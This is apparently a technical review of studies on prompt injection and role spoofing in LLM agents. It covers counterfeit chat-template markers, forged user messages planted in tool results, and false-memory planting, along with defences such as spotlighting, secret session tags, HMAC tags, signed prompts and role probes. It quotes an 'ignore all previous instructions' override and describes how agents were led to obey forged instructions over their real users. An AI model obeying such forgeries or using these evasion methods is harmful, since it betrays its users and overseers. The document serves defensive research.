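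Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controls for the role each framing claimed, because framings that claim to come from the user might be better attacks for reasons other than Userness. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01, so the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for each ten-percentage-point increase in Userness. The claimed role can't account for all of this relationship, but it is still a correlation, since the framings also differed in format and punctuation.

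Gupta and Tembey (2026) later found a similar association in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and scored 2,000 planted instructions on each for how much they resembled system text. The probability that a successful attack scored higher than a harmless prompt was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For failed attacks, it was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

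Gupta and Tembey put the planted text in the same user message as the genuine task, so their test had no tool tag for style to outweigh. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the genuine task also did better than role confusion, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Role confusion is evidently one of several internal signs that an attack is working, and not the most informative one.

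To test whether a role signal drives behaviour, researchers have to change the signal without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did this with a related signal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small older model. They found the direction in its hidden states that separates a command the user wants carried out from the same command inside a note the user wants summarised. They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools and replaced one request's value along that direction with the other's.

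In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, although a probe could already read the role there. In layers 18 to 22, the swap changed the choice 82–98% of the time. But both requests in each pair were genuine user commands, so a signal for role alone would have been almost the same in both. The direction probably also carries information about the task.

The results on realistic attacks support the causal claim less. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, planted instructions succeeded 34.6% of the time, and edits along the role direction left that rate nearly unchanged. Edits along a direction that Yu and colleagues learned from hijacked and resisted runs in the same environment lowered it to 21.2%. Yu and colleagues' role signal concerns the user's intention, not the message tag, so these results don't refute Ye and colleagues. But they show that a probe can accurately read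 a role signal that has little influence on whether an attack succeeds.

### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model can resist a planted command, a distinction they take from Wang and colleagues. With role perception, the model identifies the command as part of a tool result, which has no authority to give orders, so the wording doesn't matter. With attack memorisation, the model recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. Memorisation fails when an attacker finds a phrasing the model doesn't recognise.

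They conclude that current defences rely on memorisation. This would explain why the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked did well against fixed tests but badly against attackers who adapted.

The conclusion goes further than the probes support. They show that role perception is unreliable in a few open models, but a model can resist a command in other ways. It can decline because the command is unrelated to the user's task, or because it would be harmful whoever asked, as Claude Opus 5 seems to have done in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

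A model can also recognize the role correctly but give it the wrong weight. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of contradictory formatting and style rules. They put either one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, or both in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B followed a rule 29 percentage points less often when that rule was in the system message than when both were in the user's, which suggests that the model detected the system tag but gave the rule less weight because of it.

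Splitting the rules between two messages also changes how far apart they are, which may explain part of the drop. Still, this model most likely distinguishes the two roles and favours the user. If so, better role perception would not fix the failure, because the model overrides the instruction hierarchy despite recognising the roles.

The forgery experiments used models from 2025, and the attack has since become much less effective. In the June write-up, Ye and colleagues say that closed frontier models now mostly resist it. OpenAI's own tests show the same decline in effectiveness between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

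Newer models seem to resist by noticing that the forged text doesn't sound like their own thinking. Ye and colleagues don't count this as role perception, since it is still a judgement of style. If this is how the models resist, a model that learns to doubt reasoning-like text will sometimes doubt its real reasoning too. People who read that reasoning to predict what the model will do could then rely on it less. This worry is plausible, but the write-up includes no measurements of it, and nobody outside the companies that make closed models can run these probes on them.

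The method also suits some models better than others. Ye and colleagues could use a linear probe to separate user from assistant text in every model they tested, but to separate reasoning in fewer. They single out gpt-oss-20b, the source of the 85% readings, as especially good for this purpose.

### What this means for runtime messages

Ye and colleagues didn't test runtime notes, but their results suggest that a genuine tag could fail to protect them in two ways. First, suppose the runtime sends a system message saying that this session may not send mail, and a web page contains a note in the same terse style saying that the ban is over. A model that relies mainly on style would give the two similar authority. Second, even without an attacker, a genuine notice written as a line of data, such as a count of remaining tokens, might read so much like tool output that the model gives it the low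 authority of tool output.

Training a model to recognise fake notices by their style would lead to the same problem as with forged reasoning. A good copy has the same style as a genuine notice, so a model that rejects the copy for its style would also reject some genuine notices.

For system messages, position seems to matter even more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. The prompt averaged about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b treats whatever comes first as system text.

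This is a bad sign for runtimes that send system messages mid-conversation, though gpt-oss-20b normally receives its system message at the start, so little in its training would have taught it that one could come later. The Claude models that accept mid-conversation system messages were presumably trained on them. Ye and colleagues say that system prompt training varies widely between models, and they leave other models to future work.

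The Systemness reading is somewhat related to obedience. On 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, taken from Geng and colleagues' prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user. It scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance, while a prediction based on the number of tokens scored 0.59.

Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In the models that recognised their own messages, changing a text's label from user to assistant altered the model's next-word predictions about five times as much as changing it from user to system. A runtime depends on the distinction between user and system when its notice has to take priority over the user's instructions. However, the test texts contained no conflicting instructions, so there was little reason for the models' predictions to differ between the user and system labels.

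Tags look more effective when judged by behaviour. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' comparison, moving a rule from the user's message to the system message raised compliance by 20 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and 45 points in Gemma 4 31B. So the system tag affects compliance even in gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues studied most closely, at least for rules about format and style. Developers could run the same comparison on their own runtime notices by sending each one with and without the system role and counting how often the agent complies.

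## Counterfeit message boundaries: ChatInject and the role spoofing tests of 2026

Ye and colleagues' forgeries imitated the style of a role. An attacker can also imitate the tags, by typing a closing tag and a new opening tag in the middle of an email or web page. If the model mistakes these for real tags, it treats the text that follows as a new message from the role the attacker named.

The tokeniser should prevent this by converting typed markers into ordinary tokens, but some software converts them into real markers. Many models also treat typed markers as real even when the software converts them correctly.

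### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much counterfeit markers help an attacker who controls a tool result. They planted each malicious instruction in four forms. The first was plain text that began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. The second wrapped the same words in the target model's chat template, so the order seemed to come from the system and the instruction from the user. The other two, one plain and one wrapped, embedded the instruction in an invented seven-turn dialogue in which a user explains why she needs the task done and the assistant agrees.

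On six open-weight models, the template raised the average attack success rate of the simple instruction from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool right after reading a poisoned result, the average rose from 15.1% to 45.9%. GLM-4.5's rate on InjecAgent rose from zero to 57.3%, while Grok-2's rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's template separates roles with little more than plain words, which Chang and colleagues think gives a forged copy less authority.

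The invented dialogue succeeded on InjecAgent 52.3% of the time with the template and under 8% without it. The user's arguments were the same in both versions, so persuasion alone can't explain the difference.

Markers borrowed from another model sometimes worked too. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss markers raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, but lowered it against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.2% to 2.6%. An attacker who didn't know which model they were targeting could combine several templates in one text and still succeed more often than with plain text.

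Deleting anything in a tool result that exactly matches a known marker would miss inexact copies, which can still work. When Chang and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in their markers, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks. But the copy has to be close. When they replaced the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, success on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as with no markers.

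Chang and colleagues accessed the models through hosted services and don't report how those services tokenised the forged markers, so some may have been converted into genuine special tokens.

### When a typed marker becomes a real one

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested the two possibilities separately. They report that when a tool result contains a typed marker, vLLM, a common program for serving open models, passes it to the model as the reserved token. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, provides tokenisers with an option that encodes the same characters as ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran identical attacks both ways on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker tries to make the agent call a harmful tool. A control with the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the text ruled out length as the cause. The table gives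 attack success rates.

| Model | Typed markers become special tokens | Typed markers stay ordinary text | Plain role labels, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Correct tokenisation removed most of the attack's effect on three of the four models. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded almost as often with ordinary characters as with the real token, apparently because the model inferred from the text that a new turn had begun. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the success rate of the ordinary-text version dropped to 35.8%.

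However, the Hugging Face option covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations omit the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues found this omission in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models.

Blocking the reserved tokens stops the standard attack, but an attacker can also search for substitutes. With those tokens blocked, Zhan and colleagues tried more than a hundred alternative spellings on each model. The best one on Llama-3.1-8B replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents internally in nearly the same way. It succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% when there was no defence.

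### The same request from the real user

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models, most of them closed, with typed markers that the models received as ordinary text. They placed a forged continuation of the conversation inside a tool result. It imitates the assistant's completed answer to the user's request, followed by a new user message asking for the attacker's task.

Edelman and colleagues drew more than a hundred pairs of user and attacker tasks for each model from AgentDojo's office suite. In the control condition, the real user requested the attacker's task after her first task was done. The last column comes from their own, simpler testbed.

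| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when forged | Ratio | Forgery success in the simpler testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
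| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

The ratio is more informative than the raw attack rate because it accounts for how often a model does the tasks for the real user. Claude Sonnet 5 did 65.5% of the tasks when the real user asked and 43.2% when the request was forged, a drop of about a third. Claude Opus 5 had a lower attack rate, 29.7%, but it complied with forged requests no less often than with real ones.

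A ratio above 100% would mean that a model obeys forgeries more readily than it obeys its user. Edelman and colleagues doubt that this is true of Opus 5, since its ratio of 103.6% is within the margin of error of 100%. The ratio compares totals, so it doesn't show that a model did the same tasks in both conditions.

The simpler testbed largely avoids the problem of refusals. It has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and each can serve as either the user's task or the attacker's. Every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time when there was no attack. Under attack, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time.

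Resistance in one environment didn't carry over to the other. Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio in AgentDojo, but every forgery in the testbed succeeded against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern.

These results are hard to reconcile with Opus 5's performance in another test. In its July 2026 system card for the model, Anthropic reports a test by Gray Swan and partners in which an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts, the lowest of any model tested. Those attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data. Many of the testbed's tasks are routine, which may explain some of the gap, but about a third of its possible attacks are security-sensitive, such as paying an invoice into an outside account. Another possible explanation is that the Gray Swan attacks, which came from a public contest, included few forgeries of this kind.

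### With and without escaping

Edelman and colleagues made the permissive assumption that the attacker's text reaches the model exactly as written. Many tools escape text before passing it on, which means they substitute codes for characters that have a special function in a data format. In JSON, for example, a line break becomes a backslash and the letter n. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results in a similar format called YAML, so the ratios in the table aren't comparable with its usual scores.

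The researchers repeated the test with escaping on two models. For GPT-5.4, the ratio of forged to genuine compliance was 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. For Opus 5, the attack failed with YAML, but the ratio was 83.6% with JSON. Escaping helped somewhat, and in one case a great deal, but it wasn't a dependable defence.

That isn't surprising, because escaping is meant to protect programs. A JSON parser won't mistake an escaped line break for the end of a field, but a model can recognize that the escape code stands for a line break. JSON escaping also doesn't change the angle brackets in a typical marker. A tool could remove or rewrite them, but the altered markers in Chang and colleagues' tests show that it would also have to catch near copies.

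### Asking the model who wrote what

To find out which cues mislead models, Edelman and colleagues switched from testing models' actions to testing whether they could identify a message's source. They gave a model a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

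In one version, the researchers made the content misleading by merging several real messages into one, so a user's words might appear inside a tool result with no fake marker near them. In the other, they made the structure misleading. Every message contained random web text, which gave no hint of its author, and fake markers surrounded part of it. For each model, the researchers reported the style of fake marker that worked best.

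Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question, so this test is better evidence that both weaknesses exist than it is for ranking models on them.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions and also found that model families follow different cues. In most conflicts between a policy in the opening system or developer message and later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines, while gpt-oss, when it acted, mostly followed the policy. A runtime notice that works with one family might fail with another for reasons unrelated to any attacker.

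### Why training against one forgery leaves the other

To see how these habits develop, Edelman and colleagues trained a miniature two-layer model on conversations made of meaningless tokens. User and tool messages use the same tokens at different frequencies, so a message's content gives a clue to whether a user or a tool wrote it. The model must learn to continue the conversation one way after a user message and another way after a tool message.

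Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and 10% had boundaries made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, genuine special tokens marked every boundary.
3. In adversarial training, half the conversations included messages with content typical of the wrong role, and the model learned to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the model used a text's content to determine who wrote it, so it resisted fake boundaries but was vulnerable to misleading content. After the third stage, it resisted misleading content but was vulnerable to fake boundaries. An attack that combined fake boundaries with misleading content worked throughout.

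A network that Edelman and colleagues designed by hand helps explain the switch. To decide which role word to believe, it gives each position j in the conversation a score:

score(j) = κj + β(nⱼ + rⱼ + ηfⱼ)

Here nⱼ is 1 if the token is a role word such as "user", rⱼ is close to 1 if a real opening marker comes just before it, and fⱼ is close to 1 if an imitation marker does. The constant κ gives more weight to recent positions, and the much larger β gives more weight to role words that follow a marker. The parameter η sets how much imitation markers count, from nothing at η = 0 to as much as real markers at η = 1.

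The second and third stages of training contained no imitation markers, so fⱼ was always zero. Every value of η then gives the same predictions, so training doesn't favor the safe one. Training a model to rely less on content and more on structure can therefore leave it treating every marker as genuine. The researchers present the network as an illustration and don't prove that real training ends up at these values.

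They tested the idea on Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, by training one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified who wrote a passage. Neither copy had trained on any of the forgeries used in the test.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
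| Misleading content only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Typed copies of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Typed copies of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist little beyond the kind of forgery it was trained on. This could explain why a laboratory's model can resist most planted instructions and still obey a counterfeit user message, though outsiders can't check which forgeries the laboratories train on. The test also measured answers about who wrote a message, and an agent may act differently from how it answers.

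Edelman and colleagues don't report training a copy against both kinds at once. They concede that adding such examples might fully solve this form of spoofing in future models, but they consider the approach brittle because an attacker may find a third kind of cue.

### A detector that compares two answers

The runtime assigns each message a role, so a forgery could be detected by checking whether the model perceives a different one. Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of a tool result and asking the model whether the user had sent it. This worked perfectly on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B until the planted text included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to zero on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

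Their second method reads the model's internal activity with a role probe trained on artificial conversations filled with random tokens. The probe scores each token in a tool result for how little it resembles tool text, and the whole message gets the highest of these scores, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text.

On both models, the probe detected more than 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. It also did better than classifiers trained on examples of injections, including some much like those in the test.

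The error rates come from a fairly small sample for a tool that would run all day. There were no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs and conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. A busy agent could process 700 tool results in a day.

No attacker in these tests was trying to beat the probe, which is the larger gap. The only evasive text was the order to lie about authorship, which Edelman and colleagues wrote to defeat the questioning method. The probe caught every forgery that included it. They didn't search for text that hijacks the model while keeping the probe's score low.

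Such a search would be difficult, because the model would have to treat the text as a user's message while the probe reading that same model classified it as a tool result. But Yu and colleagues found that a probe can read a role signal that has little influence on behaviour, so an attacker might be able to change the model's behaviour without changing the probe's reading. Adaptive attackers have easily beaten other detectors, so the near-perfect scores should count as provisional.

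The probe also misses any planted instruction that isn't disguised as a message from someone else, and it needs access to the model's internal activity. For a closed model, only the company that runs it has that access.

According to the Opus 5 system card, many Anthropic products already run related "prompt injection probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Edelman and colleagues describe these as linear probes, the same simple kind they use. Anthropic's description suggests that its probes look for injections in general rather than for a mismatch between roles.

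In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, the probes lowered the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. The number of scenarios broken at least once fell from 13 to 4. The attacker had trained on those scenarios against earlier models, so it hadn't adapted to Opus 5's probes. In computer-use tests, where the model operates a screen, attacks broke one of 14 scenarios both with and without the probes. None of these figures is specific to forged user messages.

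### A user posing as the runtime

Edelman and colleagues' agent tests show that text in a tool result can pass for a message from the user. The forgeries in the other two studies also contained a fake system message, followed by a fake user message, but both were still inside a tool result. All these attacks therefore start from the lowest rank in the hierarchy. A user who pretends to be the runtime already has real authority and is trying to gain a little more, and there is much less evidence on whether that works.

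Attackers do try to fake system messages. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, has categories for plain-text system labels, imitation control tokens and planted text that poses as a system message, but a taxonomy can't show how often each technique succeeds. The most direct measurement is still the fake system message test in IH-Challenge. Training improved resistance in that test, but it included no genuine runtime notices.

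To forge a runtime notice, a user has to fake a message boundary if the runtime sends its notices as system messages, and the results on tool text make it plausible that she could. If the runtime puts its notices inside user messages, as Claude Code often does, she only has to type the reminder tags. In that case, even a model that ignored every fake boundary marker would attribute both her text and the runtime's to the user.

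The role probe wouldn't catch this attack either. Edelman and colleagues trained it to separate tool text from user and assistant text, with no examples labelled as system text. Detecting the attack would require a probe that distinguishes the system role from the user role, but Ye and colleagues' measure of the system role in gpt-oss-20b depended mostly on how early the text appeared.

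## Secret tags, signatures and labels on untrusted text

Claude Code's reminder tags contain nothing secret, so a user can type them as easily as the runtime can insert them. Developers who can't retrain a model have tried to fix this kind of weakness by changing the prompt. Some mark untrusted text to show where it begins and ends. Others mark trusted text with something an attacker shouldn't be able to reproduce.

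### Spotlighting

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft developed three ways of marking a document before a model reads it. The system prompt describes the mark and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text. They tested the methods on 1,000 documents with planted instructions to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed the planted instructions in 50–60% of cases without any defence.

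| Method | What the program does to the document | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after it | About half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a rare character | 3.1% in summaries, 8.0% in question answering |
| Encoding | Converts it to base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits | 0.0% in summaries, 1.8% in question answering |

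These tests were easy, because the attacks were variations on one simple theme and counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many mistakes when decoding base64. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for stronger models, such as GPT-4.

They also assume that attackers will eventually obtain the system prompt. An attacker who knows the delimiters can type the closing one so that the rest of the attack falls outside the marked area, so they advise against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest using a new random marker for every call. If the program picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing the marker. Five characters from a set of 32 give about 34 million possible markers.

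A defence that encodes untrusted text with ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, can be exploited because ROT13 is its own inverse. An attacker can plant text already encoded in ROT13, and the defence will turn it into a readable command.

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation from tests on emails in which a program inserted a marker every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases, which made the model less likely to read them as commands. If that is generally true, datamarking disrupts particular wordings and does little to help the model recognize where a text came from. An attacker could then keep rewording the command until it worked, which is how Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search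 beat one version of spotlighting.

### Putting untrusted text in a tool result

A developer could instead use a label that the message format already provides, by putting untrusted text in a tool result even if no tool produced it. Tool results have the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, so the text should do the least harm there. Gros and Gleave (2026) found in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that this mostly didn't work, though they had expected it to.

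Gros and Gleave used models as graders. The attacker submits a text with no real answer and tries to get a good mark. In the mock tool layout, the prompt contains an invented call to a tool that fetches the candidate's answer, and the attacker's text appears as the result. An attacking model had seven turns to improve one text against 20 questions. They ran 18 such searches for each combination of model, task and layout, and tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table gives average attack success rates on school mathematics, where the grader had to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

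| Model | Everything in one user message | Grading rules in system message | Answer in mock tool result | System message with a warning | Mock tool with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
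| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

A written warning that the answer might be manipulative almost completely protected GPT-5.4 when the answer was in the user message, but made no difference with the mock tool.

The other two tasks were to score an answer from 1 to 10 and to pick the better of two answers. Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 usable comparisons between layouts with and without the mock tool. Attacks succeeded more often with the tool in 29 comparisons, 17 of them from the mathematics task, and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

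Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. In a small replay with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's rate with the mock tool fell to 27%, and the tool no longer made things worse. However, the attacks had been found by searching against the version without reasoning.

The successful texts typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that the answer had already passed an automatic check. Gros and Gleave suspect that models believe such claims more readily in a tool result, because tools are usually a source of truth in training. This is speculation, but the hierarchy does have a gap here. It gives tool results no authority to issue orders, but an agent still has to believe most of what its tools report, and "this answer has been verified" is a report. An attacker can use the same gap by forging a runtime notice that states a false fact.

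### Document markers and a reminder

Labels did better in a study of assistants that remember facts about their users across conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents to make an assistant save a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. One of their defences adds a line before and after the document to mark it as untrusted, followed by a note in system-reminder tags. The note contains instructions to treat any commands in the document as data and not to update memory unless the user confirms the change.

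The table shows how often each assistant saved a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. The researchers produced the adapted attack by rerunning their automated search with access to the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Markers and reminder | Markers and reminder, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
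| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

The defence nearly stopped the attack on four models but was much less effective on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. It may have had almost no effect on DeepSeek, because the paper's appendix gives the rate without the defence as 82.2%. In a second set of tests, which used memories meant to change what an agent does, GPT-5.4 saved 70.0% of the false memories despite the defence and DeepSeek saved 40.5%, while no other model saved more than 2%.

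The adapted attack did worse than the original on Kimi and DeepSeek, so the last column is not a good guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Wording and placement also mattered. With only a general warning in the system prompt, GPT-5.4's attack success rate was still 96.8%. Combining the warning with the markers and reminder lowered the rate to 16.0% against the original attack and 26.4% against the adapted one. Another defence used an automatically optimised warning that explains how to tell the user's own typed request from text in a document. It stopped the original attack on GPT-5.4 entirely and kept Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised Kimi's rate to 64.6%.

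In one failed attack, the reminder appears in Kimi's reasoning as the reason for saving nothing. Plain text in typed tags can evidently work as a control signal when it is genuine, but a forged reminder might have the same effect.

### Passwords and hash-based tags

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) was an early attempt to add a secret to the user's instructions. One model rewrites the user's request so that "delete" becomes "toeowx". A second model reads the rewritten request along with any emails, and issues the deletion command only when it finds the secret word. An ordinary "delete" produces an invalid command, which the surrounding program rejects.

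No attack succeeded against either of the two models tested, but the attackers didn't know the word and sent only plain requests to delete things. One of the models, a small one that Suo fine-tuned for the purpose, failed on more than a quarter of the genuine requests in the multilingual group.

Despite the method's name, "toeowx" is a password, because anyone who has seen it once can use it to delete anything. A program computes a digital signature from a particular message, so the signature is invalid for any other message.

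Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, changed the secrets with every query and gave a program part of the checking to do. Their system works in four steps:

1. The program generates five tags with HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a code that nobody can predict without the key.
2. It wraps the user's instruction in one tag and the outside text in another.
3. It asks the model to respond to every instruction it finds, with the response to the user inside an "authorised" tag and responses to anything else inside an "unauthorised" one. The fifth tag is for the model's reasoning.
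4. It extracts whatever is inside the authorised tag and discards the rest.

Under this scheme, the model can respond to a planted instruction as long as it puts the response in the right place. Standard attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and at most 10% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 51–98% on Llama 3 8B without a defence. The scheme also made ordinary answers worse. On Llama 3, their quality fell from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10, as judged by GPT-3.5.

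Wang and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack that faked the boundaries with invented tags of the right form and told the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorised section. It never worked on GPT-3.5, but it succeeded on Llama 3 in 26–34% of cases, depending on the planted task. On InjecAgent, it failed on both models.

In the Llama 3 failures, the attacker never learned the real tags. The model had access to them and itself put the attacker's answer inside the authorised tag. The program then found the correct tag and passed the answer on, because it could check which tag surrounded an answer but not whose instruction the answer served. The success rates don't distinguish between a forged tag and an overridden instruction.

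The secret tags also contributed less than the written instructions. When Wang and colleagues removed the tags on GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 6–18% of the time, compared with 34–56% when they kept the tags and removed the sorting policy.

### A secret value for each session

A runtime could protect its control signals in a similar way. At the start of each session, it would draw a random 128-bit value (32 hexadecimal characters), put it in the system prompt and attach it to every note it sends. The system prompt would include an instruction to trust a note only if the value matches. A blind guess would be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, and even a trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.

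An attacker can get the secret value more easily by having the model repeat it than by guessing. The attacker might ask for an exact copy of the last note or a translation of the system prompt. Rehberger extracted both a secret code and a system message from GPT-4o mini with requests like these.

A tool may also be able to read the value. Many runtimes keep a log of the conversation, and a coding agent with file access may be able to open it. The model might also copy a whole note, including the value, into a search query or a message to a server that the attacker controls.

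Finally, the model may not check the value. Unlike ordinary software, it has no built-in step that compares two strings and stops if they differ, so a forged note with 32 random characters might pass because it looks right. Invented tags in the right format were part of the attack that beat FATH on Llama 3.

The easiest of these routes determines how strong the secret is. Suppose a user's attempt to extract the value works 0.05% of the time, the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. That is about 2⁻¹¹, so one attempt is about as likely to reveal the 128-bit value as one random guess is to match an 11-bit value.

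The scheme protects better against outside attackers than against users. Someone who planted a web page last month can't have known the current secret value, and would need one text to leak it and another to use it before the session ended. A user reads every answer, so after a single leak she can use the value in her next message.

The runtime could compute a separate code from the text of each note, so that a leaked value wouldn't work on new notes. A program would have to check these codes, because language models can't do so reliably.

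### Signatures that a program checks

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, divides the checking between a program and the model. The application splits the prompt into segments and gives each one a label with its type, source, time and trust rating. If C is the content of a segment and M its label, the signature is

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M)),

where C ‖ M is the two joined together, H is a function that condenses them into a short code, and SK is a private key that only the application holds. A gateway in front of the model verifies every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one is wrong. An attacker who changes a word of the content or upgrades its rating from "untrusted" to "trusted" makes the signature invalid.

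The gateway's verdict doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so arguing with the model can't change the verdict. But the model still receives the prompt as text, in which each signature is a meaningless string of characters. Peh tells the model in the prompt to respect the trust ratings, and hopes future models will learn to do so in training.

In tests on models from two providers, successful attacks using planted commands and forged labels fell from 260 out of 300 to none. With 300 cases, the true success rate for these attacks could still be as high as 1%. Peh lists persuasion among the kinds of attack the tests left out.

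The gateway can stop a forged label, but it won't stop a command planted in a restaurant review. The application has correctly signed that review as untrusted, so every signature is valid, and the attack's success depends on whether the model treats the review as untrusted. An imitation label with a misspelt tag might also get through, because the gateway's software wouldn't recognise it as a label but the model might. Chang and colleagues' altered markers worked on models this way.

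Signatures add little when the runtime builds the whole context itself, because it already knows which notes it wrote and could delete imitations without cryptography. They are more useful when a note passes through other programs or agents on its way to the model. Even then, a copied note keeps its valid signature, so someone could reuse yesterday's permission to send mail unless the gateway rejected old timestamps.

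### Genuine notes that don't decide the outcome

Suppose that authentication worked perfectly and no forged note ever fooled the model. Let f be the chance that an attacker's forgery succeeds, and g the chance that an override does. An attacker who tries both, independently, succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − f)(1 − g).

If f is 20% and g is 5% (both invented figures), the result is 24%. Reducing f to 2⁻¹²⁸ lowers the result to 5%, and a longer secret or better signature can't lower it further. A user attempting an override could even quote the correct session value back to the model, because her argument doesn't depend on who wrote the note.

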